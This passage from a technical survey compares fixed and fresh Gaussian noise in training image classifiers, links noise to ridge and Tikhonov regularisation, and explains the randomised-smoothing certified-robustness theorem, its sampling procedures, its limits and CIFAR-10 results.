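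$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}_\delta\big(y_i - w\cdot(x_i+\delta)\big)^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(y_i - w\cdot x_i\big)^2 + n\sigma^2\|w\|_2^2 .$$

The right-hand side is the error on the clean examples plus a penalty of nσ² times the squared length of the weights, and minimising it is called ridge regression. *The good, the bad and the ugly sides of data augmentation* (2022) describes the equivalence between training with noise and ridge regression as a classical result. Because the right-hand side contains no random noise, training with endless fresh noise on the same clean examples always gives the same weights, and all the variance comes from the choice of examples.

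A ridge penalty pulls the weights towards zero, which usually raises bias and lowers variance. This fits the rising bias that Yu and colleagues measured with fresh noise, and the fall in variance at high noise levels. It less obviously explains the initial rise in variance.

Real training uses a limited number of draws. *On gradient descent training under data augmentation with on-line noisy copies* (Hagiwara, 2022) analyses linear regression update by update. Fresh noise is independent of the current weights, which depend only on earlier draws, so the noise terms in the update average out to the gradient of a ridge penalty. This averaging fails when the noise is fixed, because the weights have already adapted to it. The training set includes the clean originals as well as K noisy copies of each, which reduces the penalty to K/(K+1) of what it would be without the originals. In simulations,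 training with fresh noise followed the ridge curve apart from small fluctuations. Training with fixed noise departed from the curve noticeably only in the later stages, as the weights came to depend on the noise.

### Bishop's extension to networks

In *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, Bishop (1995) extended the penalty to neural networks for small noise. He expanded the network's output around each clean input as a Taylor series and averaged over the noise. Two terms of order σ² remain. The first contains the squared first derivatives of the output, and the second multiplies the network's error by the output's second derivatives. The second term has no lower bound, so minimising it directly would be dangerous.

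Bishop showed that one can drop this term. At the minimum, the network's output for an input equals the average label for that input, up to a correction of order σ². The error therefore averages out to order σ², which makes the whole term of order σ⁴. For mean squared error, training with fresh noise then minimises

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|y_i - f(x_i)\|_2^2 \;+\; \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k,j}\left(\frac{\partial f_k}{\partial x_j}(x_i)\right)^{2},$$

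where k runs over the outputs and j over the input numbers. For a linear model the derivatives are the weights, and the ridge penalty returns. For a network, the penalty discourages outputs that change quickly near the training pictures. With cross-entropy, a loss based on the logarithm of the predicted probabilities, Bishop divides each squared derivative by $f_k(1-f_k)$. Sensitivity to the input then costs most where an output is close to 0 or 1.

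The result depends on four conditions:

- The noise is new each time training uses an example.
- The noise is small.
- The data set is large.
- The network is flexible enough to reach the average label.

Fixed noise violates the first condition. The CIFAR-10 experiment may not meet the second even with fresh noise. Yu and colleagues' lowest nonzero noise level, 0.125, gives a noise vector about 6.9 long before clipping, which is an eighth of the distance between an all-black picture and an all-white one. There is little reason to expect two terms of a Taylor series to describe a deep network over that distance. Clipping also breaks Bishop's assumption that the noise has mean zero, because clipped noise can only brighten a black pixel and darken a white one.

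Morisset, Durmus and Hardy (2026), in *Characterizing the Generalization Error of Random Feature Regression with Arbitrary Data-Augmentation*, need neither small noise nor a zero mean, but their model trains only the last layer of a network. Write $\varphi(x)$ for the numbers that the untrained layers calculate from a picture, and θ for the weights of the last layer. If the labels stay the same, averaging over endless fresh noise gives exactly

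$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(y_i - \theta\cdot\mu(x_i)\big)^2 + \theta^{\top}\Lambda\,\theta ,$$

where $\mu(x_i)$ is the average of $\varphi$ over noisy copies of $x_i$, and Λ describes how much, and in which directions, the noise makes $\varphi$ vary. The model in effect learns from averaged features, with the heaviest penalty on those that the noise disturbs most. If $\varphi$ simply returns the clipped picture, then $\mu(x_i)$ at σ = 1 is a washed-out, low-contrast version of it.

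In simulations on Gaussian data, Morisset and colleagues found that when the model's features differed from those that had generated the labels, augmentation could lower variance substantially without steadily raising bias. The steady rise in bias measured in the CIFAR-10 networks therefore doesn't follow from the penalty alone.

### One image and one noise pattern

Suppose the training set is a single image $x$ of length 1, in 100 dimensions, with label 1, and the noise level is 0.1. If the noise is redrawn indefinitely, the best weights point along the image, $w = cx$, because any other component would increase the penalty without improving the fit. The loss is $(1-c)^2 + 0.01c^2$, which is smallest at $c = 1/1.01$, so the model outputs 0.990 on the clean image.

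Now draw the noise δ once and keep it. Many sets of weights output exactly 1 on x + δ. Gradient descent from zero finds the smallest of them,

$$w = \frac{x+\delta}{\|x+\delta\|_2^2}, \qquad\text{so that}\qquad w\cdot x = \frac{1 + x\cdot\delta}{1 + 2\,x\cdot\delta + \|\delta\|_2^2}.$$

The squared length of the noise is close to 100 × 0.1² = 1, the same as that of the image. The model outputs exactly 1, the correct label, on the noisy copy but only about 0.5 on the clean image, because about half of its output on the noisy copy comes from the noise.

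A different noise draw gives nearly the same output on this image, with a standard deviation of about 0.035, so the error here is mostly bias, about 0.25. The variance appears on other inputs because the weights include a random component with a norm about half the image's. This component points in a different direction for each draw and shifts the output for any image aligned with it.

With several examples, the effect of fixed noise depends on whether there are more dimensions or more examples. If there are many more dimensions, the noise patterns are nearly at right angles to one another, and each has a squared length near dσ². The smallest weights that fit all the noisy copies then resemble a ridge solution plus a random mixture of the noise patterns, with a ridge penalty of dσ² instead of the nσ² that fresh noise gives. In the one-image example, dσ² is 1 and nσ² is 0.01. If there are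 many more examples than dimensions, no weights can fit the noise. Its effects average out across examples, so fixed noise gives nearly the same ridge solution as fresh noise.

Hagiwara found the same split in simulations with 20 examples. Fixed and fresh noise had very similar regularising effects with 15 inputs but not with 100, which he attributes to severe overfitting of the fixed noise. A linear classifier trained on 25,000 CIFAR-10 pictures has 3,072 weights per class, too few to memorise the noise, while the network that Yu and colleagues used has about 36 million weights in total.

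### From one noisy copy to many

Fixed and fresh noise are two ends of a scale. A programmer can store one noisy copy of each example, or ten, or a thousand, and with enough copies the stored set becomes a good substitute for redrawing the noise. *On the Inherent Regularization Effects of Noise Injection During Training* (Dhifallah and Lu, 2021) calculates how error changes with the number of copies in a random feature model. This is a two-layer network whose first layer has random weights that never change and turns each input into k features. Training sets only the k weights that combine those features.

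Each of the n examples appears in ℓ noisy copies, all drawn before training. To interpolate, the model must solve nℓ equations, one per copy, with k adjustable weights, which is generally possible once k reaches nℓ. The interpolation threshold therefore moves from k/n = 1 with one copy to k/n = ℓ with ℓ copies, and the peak in test error moves with it. In one of the simulations, which has 1,000 examples, the threshold is at k = 1,000 features with a single copy and would be at 10,000 with ten. Below the new threshold, the additional copies reduced test error.

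As ℓ grows, the threshold moves out of reach and the problem turns into regression on the clean examples with a weighted ridge penalty,

$$\tfrac12\big(\hat\mu_1^2\,\|Fw\|_2^2 + \mu_3^2\,\|w\|_2^2\big),$$

where F contains the random first-layer weights. The two coefficients depend on the noise level and on the activation function, the nonlinear function that the first layer applies. The first part penalises the linear response of the output to input noise, and the second penalises the rest. The activation function also changes, to one that behaves like the original averaged over the noise. In their simulations, between 70 and 180 copies were already enough to match this limit closely.

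Dhifallah and Lu write a noisy input as $a_i + \Delta z_{ij}$, where $z_{ij}$ is standard Gaussian noise, and call Δ the noise variance. But Δ multiplies the noise, so it is a standard deviation and corresponds to the noise level σ. With a linear activation function, the coefficients become $\hat\mu_1 = \Delta$ and $\mu_3 = 0$, and the penalty depends on Δ² times the squared length of the model's overall weights on the input. This agrees with the ridge derivation only if Δ is σ.

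Dhifallah and Lu's formulas rest on a conjecture that, for very large models, one can replace the nonlinear features with Gaussian ones that have the same means and correlations without changing the errors. Earlier work had proved a special case without noise. Dhifallah and Lu checked the conjecture for noisy copies by simulation, and the predictions matched closely for several activation functions, in regression and two-class classification. The simulations used Gaussian inputs, so they don't test the formulas on images. The formulas also give total test error without separating it into bias and variance. The peak appears as the number of features changes, whereas the CIFAR-10 experiment kept the network the same and raised the noise level.

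### The number of draws in denoising models

Several exact analyses from 2025 and 2026 also vary the number of noise draws, but for diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise in many small steps. These models learn by estimating the noise in noisy training pictures. Practitioners usually redraw the noise at every training step, but theorists often fix m draws per picture before training. Setting m = 1 gives fixed noise, and a very large m approaches fresh noise.

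George, Veiga and Macris (2025), in *Denoising Score Matching with Random Features*, solved a random feature model with p features for two extremes, one noise draw and endless draws. With one draw, test error shows double descent, with a peak at p = n. With endless draws and little noise, test error rises steeply near p = n and stays high beyond it, because the model starts to reproduce its training examples. More draws therefore help when p is below n and hurt when p is above n. George and colleagues saw similar harm in larger networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. When the network was large for the amount of data, it generated more near-copies of training pictures as the number of draws increased.

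This looks like the opposite of what happens with classifiers, where redrawing seems to prevent memorising. The difference lies in what the model memorises. Give an unrestricted denoiser endless noise, and its best guess at the clean picture behind a noisy input $\tilde x$ is a weighted average of the training pictures, with weights proportional to

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|\tilde x - x_i\|_2^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

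When the noise is small, nearly all the weight falls on one training picture, and the model reproduces it. A model trained with endless fresh noise can't memorise the noise patterns, but it can still memorise the clean pictures. An unrestricted classifier trained this way would use the same weights to average the labels instead of the pictures. Its answers would still depend on which pictures were in the training set, so it would have variance.

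*First Learn, Then Memorize* (Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues, 2026) gives separate equations for bias and variance with a finite m. It studies very wide networks whose weights barely change during training. Learning is then a linear problem that splits into independent patterns, each learned at its own speed. For any m, the network quickly learns one group of patterns, which describes the data as a whole. When m is above 1, there is also a second group, which describes the differences between noisy copies of the same picture. This group takes longer to learn, by a factor that grows with the number of examples, and learning it leads to memorisation.

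If training runs to the end with m above 1, the variance falls in proportion to 1/n, but a bias remains that more examples don't reduce. This lasting bias is absent when m = 1. Stopping at the best moment lets both bias and variance shrink as the number of examples grows. Urfin and colleagues also found the two groups in a practical network trained on 256 photographs of faces, with eight draws each. The share of generated pictures that were near-copies rose from 0 to 0.86 during training. In a comparison over 10,000 steps, the share stayed at zero with a penalty aimed at the slow patterns and was about 0.5 without it.

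Yu and colleagues measured a large bias and a small variance in classifiers trained on heavy fresh noise, the same pattern as in the denoising results under varied noise. The similarity may be superficial, because the lasting bias in the denoising results grows as the noise gets smaller, which is the opposite of the trend in the classifiers.

Two other papers cover a finite number of noise draws. *Double Descent and Overfitting under Noisy Inputs and Distribution Shift* (2023) gives an error formula for linear denoisers and applies it to 1,000 CIFAR images repeated up to six times, with independent noise on every copy. *Kernel Regression in Structured Non-IID Settings* (2025) includes an experiment with a small network that learns to denoise data from two Gaussian clusters. At the two lowest of the four noise levels tested, a single draw per example gave the best results.

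### Why fresh noise creates a threshold

In the random feature model, the threshold depends on counts and is the same for every noise level above zero, whereas on CIFAR-10 the threshold is itself a noise level. The difference arises because Yu and colleagues count classification errors, and a classifier only has to put each noisy copy on the right side of a boundary, while a regression model has to output the exact label on every copy. At low noise levels, a network can classify nearly all noisy versions of a picture correctly, including versions not used in training. As σ grows without limit, clipping turns each value into 0 or 1 with nearly equal chances, whatever the picture, so no classifier can recover the label. Fresh noise must therefore produce a threshold at some noise level.

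Fixed noise is much easier to fit than redrawn noise. A network that can memorise 25,000 pictures of pure noise can fit the stored pictures at any noise level, so it has no noise threshold. A count like Dhifallah and Lu's supports this. With one noisy copy per picture, the threshold stays at k/n = 1, as it would without noise, and a network with more than a thousand weights per picture is far above that. This is only a rough guide, because the weights of a deep network are not equivalent to random features. It is also an inference that the CIFAR-10 networks fitted their fixed noise.

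With fresh noise, the threshold depends on the network as well as the data. Suppose two training pictures of different classes are 8 apart. The unrestricted classifier would confuse them only if the noise moved one more than 4 towards the other. Before clipping, the chance of this is about 0.003% at σ = 1 and reaches 2% only at σ = 1.95. A picture with many close neighbours from other classes would reach 2% at a smaller σ. But unless such pictures are common in CIFAR-10, a threshold between 0 and 1 probably reflects what the network can learn in 200 epochs, not the limit of what is possible. In adversarial training, stopping at epoch 100 moved the threshold to a smaller perturbation, which also suggests that the threshold doesn't depend on the data alone.

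### Confident and unconfident errors

A simple argument about extreme cases suggests how differently the two variance curves could end, though it doesn't prove anything about networks. Suppose there are ten equally common classes and the noise is so heavy that the network learns nothing useful about clean pictures in training.

With fresh noise, the network does best by giving every class its overall frequency, 0.1. All such networks make the same predictions, so the bias is 0.9 and the variance is 0. With fixed noise, the network can fit its stored pictures with full confidence. On a new picture, it might choose a class with full confidence too, depending on accidental resemblances to the noise it has memorised. The average over many such networks is also 0.1 for every class, so the bias is still 0.9. But each network differs from the average by 0.9 on one class and by 0.1 on the other nine,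 so the variance is 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.9. The risk is therefore 0.9 with fresh noise and 1.8 with fixed noise.

Neither set of CIFAR-10 networks comes close to these limits. The risk is at most about 0.5 with fresh noise and 1.2 with fixed noise. If the fixed-noise networks were always fully confident, their error rate of about 70% would give a risk of 1.4, so they must be less than fully confident on many pictures.

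### Fixed noise can also produce a peak

It is tempting to conclude that variance must rise steadily whenever the noise is fixed, but linear regression provides counterexamples. Suppose each input is a single number, the label equals the input, and there are many examples, with a mean square of 1. The correct weight is then 1. With fixed noise, the fitted weight averages about 1/(1 + σ²), the same value that endless fresh noise gives. For large n, the variance of the weight over different noise draws, with the examples unchanged, is approximately

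$$\frac{\sigma^2(1+\sigma^4)}{n\,(1+\sigma^2)^4}.$$

The variance rises to a peak of 1/(8n) at σ = 1, then falls, returning at σ = 2 to its value at σ = 0.5. It falls because heavy noise pulls the weight towards zero, which leaves less of it to vary. The peak is unrelated to an interpolation threshold, because a single weight cannot fit many noisy examples exactly at any noise level above zero.

Interpolating at every noise level doesn't guarantee a steady rise either. In the one-image example, the model always fits its noisy copy exactly. The random part of its weights has a squared length of about dσ²/(1 + dσ²)², which rises to 0.25 at σ = 0.1, then falls to 0.01 at σ = 1. Heavy noise makes the input longer, so smaller weights are enough to produce an output of 1.

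A classifier trained with cross-entropy has no such fixed target. Its loss keeps falling as its outputs become more confident, so its weights keep growing. Take the same image of length 1, let the model choose between two classes, and start the weights at zero. Every update moves the weights along the noisy copy, x + δ. After long training, the model confidently assigns the clean image to the right class if $x\cdot(x+\delta) = 1 + x\cdot\delta$ is positive, and to the wrong class if it is negative. Since $x\cdot\delta$ is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, we can calculate the bias and variance over different noise draws:

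| Noise level σ | Chance of the wrong class | Bias | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 0.001 | 0.044 |
| 1 | 15.9% | 0.050 | 0.267 |
| 2 | 30.9% | 0.190 | 0.427 |
| 4 | 40.1% | 0.322 | 0.481 |
| Limit as σ grows | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Both now rise across the whole range of noise levels, as they do for fixed noise on CIFAR-10. With unlimited fresh noise, the weights would point in the direction of the clean image. The model would always choose the right class, but its confidence would fall towards one half as the noise grew, and its variance would be zero. A steady rise in variance thus seems to require confident outputs as well as fixed noise. The noise levels in the table apply to an image of length 1 and don't carry over to CIFAR-10 images, which usually have a much greater length.

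The example also does not match one of the measured regularities. Its variance is larger than its bias at every noise level, whereas Yu and colleagues found that bias was the larger part of the risk. Networks trained on thousands of pictures can share mistakes, which adds to the bias, and a model of a single image cannot reproduce this effect.

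## The guarantee that randomised smoothing proves

Randomised smoothing guarantees that no perturbation shorter than the certified radius can change the majority vote on a given picture, whereas bias and variance are averages over many test pictures. Three papers proved guarantees of this kind for Gaussian noise, and each obtained a larger radius than the one before from the same votes.

### From privacy to a tight bound

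The first guarantee came from differential privacy, which protects databases by adding randomness to a calculation so that changing one record barely changes the probabilities of the possible results. Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, treated a picture as the database and its pixels as the records. Noise that limits how much any small change to the picture can alter the result also limits what an attacker can do with such a change.

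Suppose the leading class has probability $p_A$ under noise and the runner-up has $p_B$. With enough Gaussian noise, an attack of a given length can reduce $p_A$ to no less than $(p_A-\gamma)/e^{\beta}$ and raise $p_B$ to no more than $e^{\beta}p_B+\gamma$, where β and γ measure the strength of the privacy guarantee. The leader therefore stays ahead if

$$p_A > e^{2\beta}p_B + (1+e^{\beta})\gamma .$$

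With more noise or a shorter attack, β and γ can be smaller. The certified radius is the length of the longest attack for which some permitted β and γ satisfy the inequality.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*, replaced this argument with one based on Rényi divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Changing the winner of the vote requires a minimum divergence between the votes before and after the attack. A short perturbation can't produce that much, because the divergence between the votes is never larger than the divergence between the two clouds of noisy pictures. The resulting radius is

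$$\sup_{a>1}\ \sigma\sqrt{-\frac{2}{a}\log\!\Big(1-p_A-p_B+2\big(\tfrac12(p_A^{1-a}+p_B^{1-a})\big)^{\frac{1}{1-a}}\Big)} .$$

Cohen and colleagues then found the largest radius that anyone can prove from $p_A$ and $p_B$ alone. The table compares the three bounds for two classes at σ = 0.5.

| $p_A$ | Lecuyer and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Cohen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
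| 0.99 | 0.28 | 0.95 | 1.16 |
| 0.999 | 0.28 | 1.29 | 1.55 |

The radii in the first column hardly grow because the privacy result for Gaussian noise requires β to be at most 1. They can't exceed 0.57σ, even when the vote is unanimous.

### The theorem and its proof for two classes

Keep δ for the noise and write $v$ for the attacker's perturbation. Let $f$ be any function that returns a class, whether deterministic or random. Suppose that at the picture $x$ it returns class $c_A$ with probability at least $p_A$ under the noise, and every other class with probability at most $p_B$, where $p_A \ge p_B$. Then the smoothed classifier returns $c_A$ at $x+v$ for every $v$ with $\|v\|_2 < R$, where

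$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big).$$

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a Gaussian value with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability back into z. With two classes, $p_B = 1-p_A$ and the formula reduces to $R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. At σ = 0.5, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64 when $p_A$ = 0.90 and 0.5 × 2.33 = 1.16 when $p_A$ = 0.99. It is zero when $p_A$ = 0.5. Raising σ usually lowers $p_A$, so the radius increases only if $p_A$ doesn't fall too much.

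The proof for two classes uses only one fact about $f$. The noisy copies of $x$ form a cloud centred on $x$, and $f$ returns $c_A$ on a share $p_A$ of that cloud. The attack moves the centre to $x+v$. We then look for the function that, among all those consistent with $p_A$, returns $c_A$ on the smallest share of the shifted cloud.

The answer depends on how much more likely each point $z$ is under the shifted cloud than under the original one. That ratio is

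$$\exp\!\left(\frac{v\cdot(z-x)-\tfrac12\|v\|_2^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

The ratio grows in the direction of the attack and is constant at right angles to it. The worst function therefore returns $c_A$ at the points furthest in the opposite direction, where the ratio is smallest, until they make up its share $p_A$. It returns the other class everywhere else. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result about the most powerful statistical tests, implies that no other function does worse.

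This worst case is a linear classifier. Its boundary is flat, perpendicular to $v$, and at a distance of $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ from $x$. The attack moves the centre of the cloud towards the boundary by $\|v\|_2$, which leaves $c_A$ with a share of

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{\|v\|_2}{\sigma}\right).$$

The theorem is that $c_A$'s share of the vote stays above one half as long as $\|v\|_2 < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. With σ = 0.5 and $p_A$ = 0.90, this radius is 0.64. A perturbation of length 0.4 leaves $c_A$ with at least 68% of the vote, and one of length 0.64 could reduce it to 50%.

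With more classes, the proof uses two flat boundaries, one for the leader and one for the runner-up, and finds the attack length at which their vote shares become equal. The same construction shows that the bound is tight, because for any perturbation longer than R there is a base classifier with the same $p_A$ and $p_B$ whose vote changes. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) gives a shorter proof of the guarantee, using the fact that Φ⁻¹ of a class's vote share can change by at most $\|v\|_2/\sigma$.

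The number of pixels doesn't appear in the formula, because the worst case depends only on the component of the noise along $v$. Higher resolution still helps indirectly, because averaging each two-by-two block of pixels halves the noise level. A picture with twice the width and height can therefore have twice as much noise added for the same $p_A$, which doubles its certified radius.

### PREDICT and CERTIFY

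In practice, Cohen and colleagues work from a sample of votes, using one procedure to predict a class and another to also certify a radius.

PREDICT runs the base classifier on n noisy copies of the input and compares the counts of the two most common classes. If those two classes were equally likely, each vote for one of them would be like a fair coin toss. PREDICT returns the leading class only if coin tosses would produce a split at least this uneven with probability at most α, and otherwise it abstains. With 100 copies, α = 0.001 and votes for only two classes, the leading class needs at least 67 votes. The chance of returning a class other than the smoothed classifier's true answer is then at most α.

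On ImageNet at σ = 0.25, PREDICT abstained on 12% of images when it used 100 noisy copies of each, and on 1% when it used 10,000. An attacker can make abstention much more common, because a perturbation slightly shorter than R may leave the leading class with just over half the vote. The exact smoothed classifier would still give the same answer, but PREDICT would usually abstain.

CERTIFY works as follows:

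1. Run the base classifier on 100 noisy copies and choose the most common class.
2. Run it on 100,000 new copies and count how often that class appears.
3. From the count, calculate a lower bound on the class's true probability that holds with a confidence of 1 − α.
4. If the bound is one half or less, abstain. Otherwise return the class and the radius $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{bound})$.

The last step assigns all the remaining probability to a single rival class, which can only make the radius smaller. Step 2 needs new copies because if a class was chosen for a lucky count, using the same votes to estimate its probability would inflate the estimate.

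The certified radius depends heavily on the sample size. At σ = 0.5 and α = 0.001, 90 votes out of 100 certify a radius of only 0.38, while 90,000 out of 100,000 certify 0.63, close to the 0.64 we would get if we knew the true probability was 0.9.

Sampling also limits the radius that can be certified. Suppose the base classifier returns the same class everywhere, so the true radius is infinite. It returns that class for all n noisy copies, but this could also happen if the class's probability were slightly below 1. The best lower bound on the probability is therefore $\alpha^{1/n}$, and the certified radius is $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\alpha^{1/n})$. With 100,000 copies and α = 0.001, the bound is 0.99993 and the radius is 3.81σ, which is 1.91 at σ = 0.5 and 0.95 at σ = 0.25. The limit grows very slowly with the number of copies, from 3.20σ with 10,000 to 5σ with about 24 million. The formula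 from Cohen and colleagues gives about 218,000 copies for 4σ, although they state roughly 100,000.

The value of α limits the chance that CERTIFY returns a wrong certificate for any one picture. At α = 0.001, certifying all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures could produce up to ten wrong certificates on average. *LipNeXt* (2026), which develops networks with deterministic guarantees, argues that even an error rate below 0.1% rules the method out where security is critical, and that reducing the rate further takes significantly more noisy copies. But when the vote is unanimous, cutting α from 0.001 to 0.0001 without shrinking the radius takes only a third more copies. Rounding is a separate source of error, because the proof assumes exact arithmetic. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (2022) constructs a simple classifier for which ordinary computer arithmetic produces wrong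 certificates.

The main practical drawback is that certification is slow. Cohen and colleagues took 15 seconds on a graphics card to certify one CIFAR-10 picture. At that rate, the whole test set would take about 42 hours.

### The certificate does not depend on training

The theorem assumes nothing about training, so *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) can write the certificate as a function of the class probability alone. CERTIFY therefore works the same way on a network trained on fixed noise as on one trained on fresh noise. If both networks return the right class on 90% of new noisy copies of an image at σ = 0.5, both have a certified radius of 0.64.

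Conversely, a network trained on fresh noise has no certificate unless its prediction is a majority vote over noisy copies of the picture. Yu and colleagues measured the bias and variance of networks without this vote, so those networks have no certificate. Similarly, Li and colleagues train a network to give similar outputs for a picture and its noisy copy, but they don't claim that this training alone makes it robust to attack. Their guarantee comes from the noise they add at prediction.

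Yu and colleagues' networks can be certified even though their training uses clipping. The theorem requires unclipped Gaussian noise on the input, but $f$ can be any function, so clipping can be its first step. Fixed noise is a problem only in the vote. The statistical bound assumes that the noise for each copy is drawn independently of the other copies and of the picture, and an attacker who knew the draws in advance could choose a perturbation that exploits them.

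Training still matters because it determines how often the network is right under new noise, which sets $p_A$ and therefore the radius. At σ = 0.5 with two classes, a network with a $p_A$ of 0.60 has a radius of 0.13, compared with 0.64 at 0.90. If the right class has a probability below one half, CERTIFY will almost never certify it. Lecuyer and colleagues note that their certificates would in theory remain valid without noise during training, but when they removed it, the network had almost no certified accuracy. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, also found that certified accuracy fell sharply for networks trained only on clean images.

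A programmer can raise $p_A$ without retraining the classifier. Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Denoised Smoothing*, put a second network in front of an existing classifier to remove the Gaussian noise from each copy. The two networks together are a function from pictures to classes, so the theorem applies to them unchanged.

### Why train on noise at all

Cohen and colleagues justify training on noise by arguing that, for a good certificate, the base classifier should return the right class $y_i$ with high probability on noisy copies of each training picture $x_i$. One way to express this goal is to maximise the sum of $\log \mathbb{P}_\delta(f(x_i+\delta)=y_i)$ over the training set. Gradient methods can't maximise this sum directly, because a classifier's answer jumps between classes instead of changing smoothly.

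The first step replaces the jump with something smooth. Write $s(x)_y$ for the probability that the network assigns to class y. This is the output of a softmax, a function that turns the network's scores into positive numbers adding up to 1, with most of the total going to the highest score. It approximates an indicator that is 1 when y wins and 0 otherwise. The second step is Jensen's inequality: the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms. Together they give

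$$\log \mathbb{P}_\delta\big(f(x_i+\delta)=y_i\big)\;\approx\;\log \mathbb{E}_\delta\big[s(x_i+\delta)_{y_i}\big]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_\delta\big[\log s(x_i+\delta)_{y_i}\big].$$

The last expression is the negative of the cross-entropy loss averaged over noise, so lowering that loss raises a lower bound on the middle expression, which approximates the goal. For example, if the network gives the right class 0.9 on one noisy copy and 0.5 on another, the average of the logarithms is −0.40, which is below the logarithm of the average, −0.36.

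The argument depends on the average over δ, which fresh noise approximates over many epochs. Fixed noise replaces this average with a single value per picture, $\log s(x_i+\delta_i)_{y_i}$, and the weights adapt to that $\delta_i$. A network that has memorised its stored pictures can reach a training loss near zero and still misclassify most new noisy copies of the same pictures. Jensen's inequality then gives no useful bound, because the training loss no longer estimates an average over noise.

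This doesn't show that training with fixed noise must give a low $p_A$. A network trained this way has at least learned from noisy pictures, and may handle new noise much better than one trained on clean pictures. We can only find out how much better by measuring it.

The argument has gaps for fresh noise too. If a network gives the right class a probability of 0.4 on every noisy copy and each of nine others less than 0.07, the right class wins every vote, but its average softmax probability is only 0.4. Jensen's inequality can also be loose when errors are rare but confident. If the network gives the right class a probability of 1 on 99% of copies and 10⁻¹⁰ on the rest, the logarithm of the average is −0.01 but the average of the logarithms is −0.23. The argument also applies only to training pictures, whereas certified accuracy depends on new ones.

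Cohen and colleagues suspected that a better training method was possible. Salman, Yang and colleagues found one that attacks the smoothed classifier during training. They did not change the certification procedure, and they attributed their larger certified radii entirely to better base classifiers.

### Limits of the certificate

The certificate applies to the vote, and the base classifier can disagree with the vote even on the clean image. Cohen and colleagues give a one-dimensional example with σ = 1, in which the base classifier $f$ returns class B between −0.613 and 0.613 and class A everywhere else. At x = 0, $f$ returns B, but the noisy input falls in the middle interval only 46% of the time, so the vote goes to A with a certified radius of 0.1.

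The certified radius R can be smaller than the true radius, and the theorem does not establish whether the prediction changes beyond R. In the same example, moving x away from 0 only makes the noise less likely to land in the middle interval, so A wins the vote everywhere and the true radius is infinite. The exception is a linear classifier with two classes, for which the vote always agrees with the base classifier and R is the exact distance to the boundary.

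The radius is also a Euclidean length, and an attacker may instead be limited in how much they can change each pixel value. A radius of 0.64 on CIFAR-10 covers every perturbation that changes each value by less than about 2.9/255. To cover the common limit of 8/255, the radius would have to exceed 1.74, which at σ = 0.5 requires a $p_A$ above 0.9997. Slightly rotating or shifting a picture can move it a Euclidean distance much greater than 1.74.

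Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certificates of this kind don't yet make a system secure. A certificate gives a lower bound on the distance to the nearest input with a different answer, but the classifier's current answer may be wrong. They imagine a classifier that gives the same class a probability of 0.75 on every input. At σ = 0.5 with two classes, every picture would have a certified radius of 0.34, however inaccurate the classifier was. An attacker can also move a picture of a cat well into the region where the vote goes to dog, and the altered picture may have a large certified radius too. Benchmarks avoid this problem because the tester knows the right labels and counts only correct answers.

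A certificate can show that an attack didn't change the classifier's answer if the defender can put a limit on the attack. Suppose an incoming picture has a certified radius of 0.64 and no attacker could have moved it by more than 0.5. The original picture then lies inside the certified radius and would have received the same answer, though that answer may still be wrong. In a deployed system such a limit is often hard to justify, since nothing forces an attacker to keep the perturbation small. Cullen and colleagues conclude that the only reliable, actionable information from certification is the absence of a certificate, but this goes too far when the defender can limit the attack.

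They also warn that certificates can help attackers, who can use a published radius to rule out places to search. More broadly, they worry about "security theater", in which people who hear the word "guarantee" may neglect other protections. They accept that partial protection is better than none, but think complacency is likely to outweigh the benefit. This is a prediction about how people will behave, and they call for research on how the presentation of certificates affects users' expectations.

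## Certified accuracy under different training noise

The usual baseline for certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 comes from Cohen and colleagues (2019). They trained a 110-layer network at each of four noise levels and used the same level in the vote as in training. They certified all 10,000 test images, using 100,000 noisy copies of each. The table gives certified accuracy in percent, which at radius 0 is the share of images that the smoothed classifier gets right without abstaining.

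| Noise level σ | Radius 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 83 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 77 | 61 | 42 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 66 | 55 | 43 | 32 | 22 | 14 | 8 |
| 1.00 | 47 | 41 | 34 | 28 | 22 | 17 | 14 |

As the training noise grows, accuracy at radius 0 falls from 83% to 47%, and larger radii become certifiable. Certified accuracy is zero at radii above 3.81σ, the largest radius that can be certified with 100,000 noisy copies of an input. This limit is 0.46 at σ = 0.12 and 0.95 at σ = 0.25.

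The larger radii don't mean that heavy noise makes the vote more decisive. A picture has a certified radius of σ when the right class gets about 84% of the vote, and 2σ when it gets about 98%. We can therefore convert the table into vote shares:

| Noise level σ | Pictures where the right class gets over 50% | Over 84% | Over 98% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 77% | 61% | 42% |
| 0.50 | 66% | 43% | 22% |
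| 1.00 | 47% | 22% | – |

The network trained at σ = 1 has a large voting margin on far fewer images than the network trained at σ = 0.25. It certifies large radii only because the same vote share gives a radius four times as large.

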